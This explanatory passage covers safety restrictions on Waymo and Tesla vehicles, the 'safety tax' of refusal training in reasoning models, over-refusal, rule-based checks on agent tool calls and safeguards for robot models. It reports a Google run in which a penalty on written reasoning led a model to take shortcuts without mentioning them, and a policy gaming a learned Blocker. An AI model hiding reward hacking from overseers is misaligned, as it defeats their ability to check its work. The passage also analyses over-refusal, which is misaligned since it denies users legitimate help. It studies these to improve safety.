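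On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet. One was for the cars' response to police hand signals, which Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other was for their response to closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix for this as of 30 November, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

A ban like this can create the deadlock described in the previous section, where a blocked action yields no data that could justify allowing it. Waymo avoids this by continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who act as a safeguard while the cars gather the missing data. Each of these test miles requires a paid driver.

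### Tesla's driver-assistance recalls

Tesla's driver-assistance software steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose Full Self-Driving Beta software was designed to roll through some all-way stops at low speed when it detected no other road users nearby. Tesla disabled the feature with an update. This recall is the closest one described here to masking, because engineers removed one action and left the others unchanged.

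Removing the intentional rolling stop did not guarantee that the cars would stop, because a car could still misjudge a junction. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same product for several faults, including entering junctions with stop signs without coming to a complete stop.

Tesla's December 2023 recall covered about two million cars and restricted the human driver more than the software. NHTSA had found that Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it, so Tesla added alerts and checks on drivers' attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether these changes were enough, because updated cars had continued to crash.

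### What the restrictions cost

The clearest drawback of these restrictions is lost service. By 21 May 2026 Waymo had stopped operating in five cities because of flood risk, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The cities were Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. San Antonio had been without service since late April, when floodwater swept an empty car into a creek. The freeway restriction in May stopped passenger trips on freeways for about two months.

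Trips also take longer, though the recall reports do not record how much longer. In a hypothetical example, a 12-mile freeway trip at 60 mph takes 12 minutes, while a 13-mile trip through city streets at an average of 25 mph takes 31. Most of this delay comes from over-blocking, because most stretches of freeway have no closed lanes on a given day. Waymo accepts the delay because its cars cannot yet reliably detect which stretches have closed lanes.

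Austin's school district requested a narrower restriction, asking Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, when children use the buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced a software recall. The district's proposal would have prevented nearly all the violations, but it would also have ended service at busy times of day. Its effect on children's safety is less certain. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of illegal passes that school year, and that officials blamed human drivers for the vast majority. If passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, the effect would have depended on which kind of car illegally passed buses more often per trip.

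Caution can also obstruct traffic. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they could not handle the loss of traffic signals. But reducing caution too much is dangerous, as the school-bus fault shows, because it came from a feature meant to stop the cars from blocking others.

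### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo's main evidence that its cars are safe is a comparison with human drivers. The company calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the 82% reduction at 841 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes (roughly 0.7 per million miles), while comparable human drivers would have had about 1,026 (roughly 3.8 per million miles).

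The result depends on the estimate for human drivers. Waymo's researchers published a method in 2025 that bases this estimate on police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, with more weight given to the places where Waymo's cars drove most. Because the estimate covers only surface streets, the comparison provides little evidence about freeways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports overall rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but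 only 35% lower in San Francisco.

A company's overall crash rate can therefore improve relative to human drivers' without any change in its software. If human drivers crashed equally often per mile in Phoenix and San Francisco, a company that split its miles evenly between the two cities would have a crash rate 56% below theirs. If it drove 80% of its miles in Phoenix instead, its rate would be 68% below theirs.

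The software changes too, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so they drove more than 60% of the 270 million miles in the following year, on newer software and partly on newly opened roads. The total does not show the effect of any one restriction separately from the effects of everything else that changed.

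The count of injury crashes also omits the fault that led to the freeway ban, because none of the incidents in October and November 2026 caused a collision or an injury. California's order and Waymo's 82% figure are compatible because the average risk can be low even when the risk in one situation is high, which is also why a cost limit can permit a dangerous route.

The incident counts do not show whether the June software helped. Waymo disclosed 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but the change in the rate per closure depends on how many closures its cars met. The rate fell by 58% if they met twice as many in the autumn and rose by 69% if they met half as many. The incidents are also not independent. Seven of the 13 in spring happened on one day, and cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the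 same closure.

To measure the effect of a fix, Waymo would have to publish how many closures each software version encountered and how many it entered. If a version encountered 300 closures and entered none, the company could be 95% confident that it enters fewer than 1% of closures, as long as the 300 were varied enough to count as separate tests.

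## Making language models and the agents built on them more cautious

A language model is also a policy, because it picks each word based on the text so far. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning. Its output may be an answer for a person to read. In an agent, a program built around a language model, the output may also be a tool call, which is text that makes other software run code, move money or delete a file. Some robots use related models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

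Shields and safety filters rely on a model of what can follow each action and a definition of failure, and engineers usually have neither for language models. Nobody can list everything that might happen after an agent sends an email, so engineers cannot compute a safe set. Harm is also often a matter of judgment. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that adjusts drug doses by itself, which a hospital might consider unsafe and a research laboratory might allow.

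### The safety tax

Developers make language models more cautious mainly by retraining them to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this retraining affects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The main test model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training the general-purpose model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked examples of reasoning.

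Huang and colleagues trained this model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. They compared two datasets, DirectRefusal, in which responses consist of a short, fixed thought and then a refusal, and SafeChain, in which responses begin with long reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests of mathematics and science, and the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. A separate network classified the answers as harmful or not.

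| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training on DirectRefusal removed almost all harmful answers, but the model lost more reasoning ability than its reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as it did before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call the lost ability the safety tax and conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

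The results on two other models look less like a trade-off between ability and safety. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by 8 points, while the model's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

The three sources of lost performance described earlier help explain this. The rule itself causes almost none of the loss here, because a model can refuse every harmful question and still solve every mathematics problem. The safety tax must therefore be mostly learning loss. Training on refusals changes weights that the model also uses for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and notes that a slight loss remains even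 with methods designed to prevent it. But if the loss comes from how the model learns, better training should be able to reduce it.

### Reducing the tax

SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek-derived model lost so little performance because the examples resembled its own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the restatements. They kept the original example where a restatement was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it.

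Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests on three safety tests.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, restated examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, restated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
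| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Restating the examples recovered 77% of the lost reasoning score with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. The model still lost 9 to 16 points, and with DirectRefusal it became somewhat less safe.

Xie and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning declined more when the training data differed more from what the model would have written. This is similar to the argument for staying close to a trusted policy, except that here engineers trust the original model for its skill, not its safety. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. It may already have been able to recognise harmful requests, in which case much of a larger dataset would weaken its reasoning without making it much more cautious. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses no outside examples and instead steers the model to write its own.

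Another approach changes the updates instead of the data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning tasks together. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss, so that training moves the weights against each of them. With step size $\eta$, adding the safety update to a reasoning update lowers reasoning performance by approximately

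$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r \rangle.$$

If the inner product is positive, the safety update also helps reasoning. If it is negative, the two updates conflict, and the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

For a model with only two weights, suppose the reasoning gradient is $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their inner product is −0.6, and the corrected safety gradient is $(0, 0.8)$, which is 20% shorter but no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also projects safety updates to preserve general abilities.

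Sun and colleagues report that the method kept general reasoning intact on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each update, and small higher-order losses can add up over thousands of updates. The method also protects only the abilities that the reasoning examples exercise. To keep the safety gradient large, it selects the examples that conflict least with that gradient, so it gives the least protection to the abilities most at risk.

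### Refusals of harmless requests

A cautious model may also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. This is the equivalent of over-blocking in language models, and the usual safety score does not detect it. Huang and colleagues measured reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, and a model that refused every question would have scored perfectly on harmful answers. Models can easily learn to over-refuse from the DirectRefusal dataset because it contains only questions to refuse.

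Huang and colleagues' set of harmful questions includes a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. They consider answering it a clear violation of the safety rule, though a translator might consider the question ordinary. After training on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but no longer got the word right.

Safety tests can also give conflicting results. The model that Xie and colleagues trained on the original R1-ACT examples responded safely to 98.4% of requests on three tests, but on a fourth, BeaverTails, 40% of its answers were harmful. The tests use different questions, and BeaverTails uses its own network to judge the answers. Whether a developer kept making this model more cautious would therefore depend on which tests they relied on.

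Even a low rate of over-refusal matters when most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly refuses 99 and wrongly refuses 999, so 91% of its refusals are mistakes. Halving the over-refusal rate would prevent about 500 wrong refusals, while refusing every harmful request would prevent one more harmful answer. The second change could still be worth more if that answer would do great damage, so developers need to judge how bad each kind of error is before choosing a refusal rate.

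Sun and colleagues try to reduce over-refusal by rewarding usefulness as well as safety. They give a higher reward to refusals that offer safe, constructive advice, and they train the model on both harmless and harmful requests. They report significantly less over-refusal than with earlier methods.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Their method also rewards the model for written reasoning that assesses the request's safety and contains no harmful content. An accident at Google suggests that this carries a risk. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%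 to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

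If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start of training there were 1,260 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 459, while open ones would have fallen only from 888 to 801. An engineer who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved a lot, although its behavior had become worse.

A penalty on reasoning can fail in this way because the model can avoid it either by stopping the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. The override penalties described earlier don't have this weakness, because a robot's policy can reduce them only by proposing commands closer to the permitted ones. The nearest parallel among the control experiments is the learned Blocker in *Road Runner*, where the policy learned to gain reward by dying in a way the Blocker did not recognise.

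Engineers who use penalties to make a language model more cautious should therefore penalise the unwanted action itself where they can detect it, not the reasoning, so that they can still use the reasoning to check the model. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise its models' reasoning. Sun and colleagues grade both the reasoning and the final answers, and reward consistency between them, which may limit the problem. To find out whether it does, they would need to measure harmful behaviour without relying on the reasoning or the grader used in training.

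### Written rules for tool calls

An agent's tool calls are easier to restrict than its reasoning, because software can inspect each call before carrying it out. Wang and colleagues created a small language for writing such restrictions. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule might check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

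The rules run outside the language model, so the model needs no retraining and incurs no safety tax. Unlike a shield, the rules do not account for what could happen later, so they may stop an agent halfway through a job, such as after it has deleted the old files but before it has saved the new ones.

Wang and colleagues first tested hand-written rules on an agent that plans a household robot's actions. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. The rule writers worked from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the results are little evidence of how well the rules would work against hazards that nobody has described.

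One rule stopped 96 hazardous tasks by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. Such a list is conservative by design, because it blocks pouring onto anything unlisted, whether that is a laptop or a harmless object that someone forgot to include.

The second test gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs for human review. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so 17% of the flags were false alarms. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it does not measure how often the rules would interrupt them.

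Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and about 1 millisecond for the household agent, whose runs averaged 9.8 seconds. This is a far smaller slowdown than Corsi and colleagues measured with their shield, partly because the rules check much less and partly because a language model is so slow that a few milliseconds hardly matter. Human review adds a longer delay. At one minute per program, reviewing the 58 false alarms would take nearly an hour.

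Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household agent, the paper reports 96% precision and 71% recall, so nearly all the blocked actions were hazardous, but 29% of the hazards got through. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 96% as the share of hazards caught.) In tests with driving software, hand-written rules prevented all eight kinds of traffic violation, while o1's rules prevented five.

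Some of the machine-written rules were too strict and others too lenient. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another of its rules did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. For the driving software, it wrote a rule that stopped the car abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance and allowed overtaking. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements, which gives part of the work back to human experts.

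Rules suit actions that software can recognise, such as a transfer or a deletion, but a rule against misleading paragraphs is harder to write. For text, engineers can instead use data to set a confidence threshold, as Prinster and colleagues did with medical answers, though they still need someone to label which claims are false.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Researchers call the robot models mentioned above vision-language-action models. They combine the risks of physical controllers and language models, because the robot can both collide with something and carry out a harmful instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that feedback from physical trials is expensive and that unsafe exploration by a robot, unlike text generation, has physical consequences.

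SafeVLA (2025) retrains such models under a limit on expected cost, much as Lagrangian training does for other policies. *VLSA*, published later in 2025, repeats a general criticism of cost limits, that training with them treats safety as a soft objective and does not enforce any boundary once the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) adds that such training often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious.

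ShieldVLA trains a critic to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid failure, which approximates the reachability analysis described earlier. The policy is trained to maximize reward when the critic rates the situation as recoverable, and to recover when the robot is near unsafe states. Another model that interprets images scores safety against written criteria, so nobody has to label each moment by hand. On five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, the method cut accumulated safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. The gain in both suggests that SafeVLA's lower success was partly due to learning loss, as with the safety tax, and not only to acting safely.

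*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the dangerous part of training into a world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow each movement. The policy practises on these predictions, which include an estimate of collision risk, so its mistakes cause no damage. The training depends on accurate predictions, and a policy trained for reward may learn to exploit errors in them.

Engineers can also leave the model frozen and use a separate system to correct the robot's movements. *VLSA* proposes a safety layer that needs no training and imposes explicit constraints while the robot runs. In the experiment with moving hazards described earlier, a safeguard of this kind more than halved the share of episodes with a collision, without a detectable loss of task success.

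A collision filter does not account for the purpose of a movement, so it would let a robot pour water over a laptop as long as the arm touched nothing. A written rule could stop the pouring but would not keep the robot's elbow from hitting a lamp. A household robot needs both safeguards, and each will sometimes block a harmless action that the other would allow.
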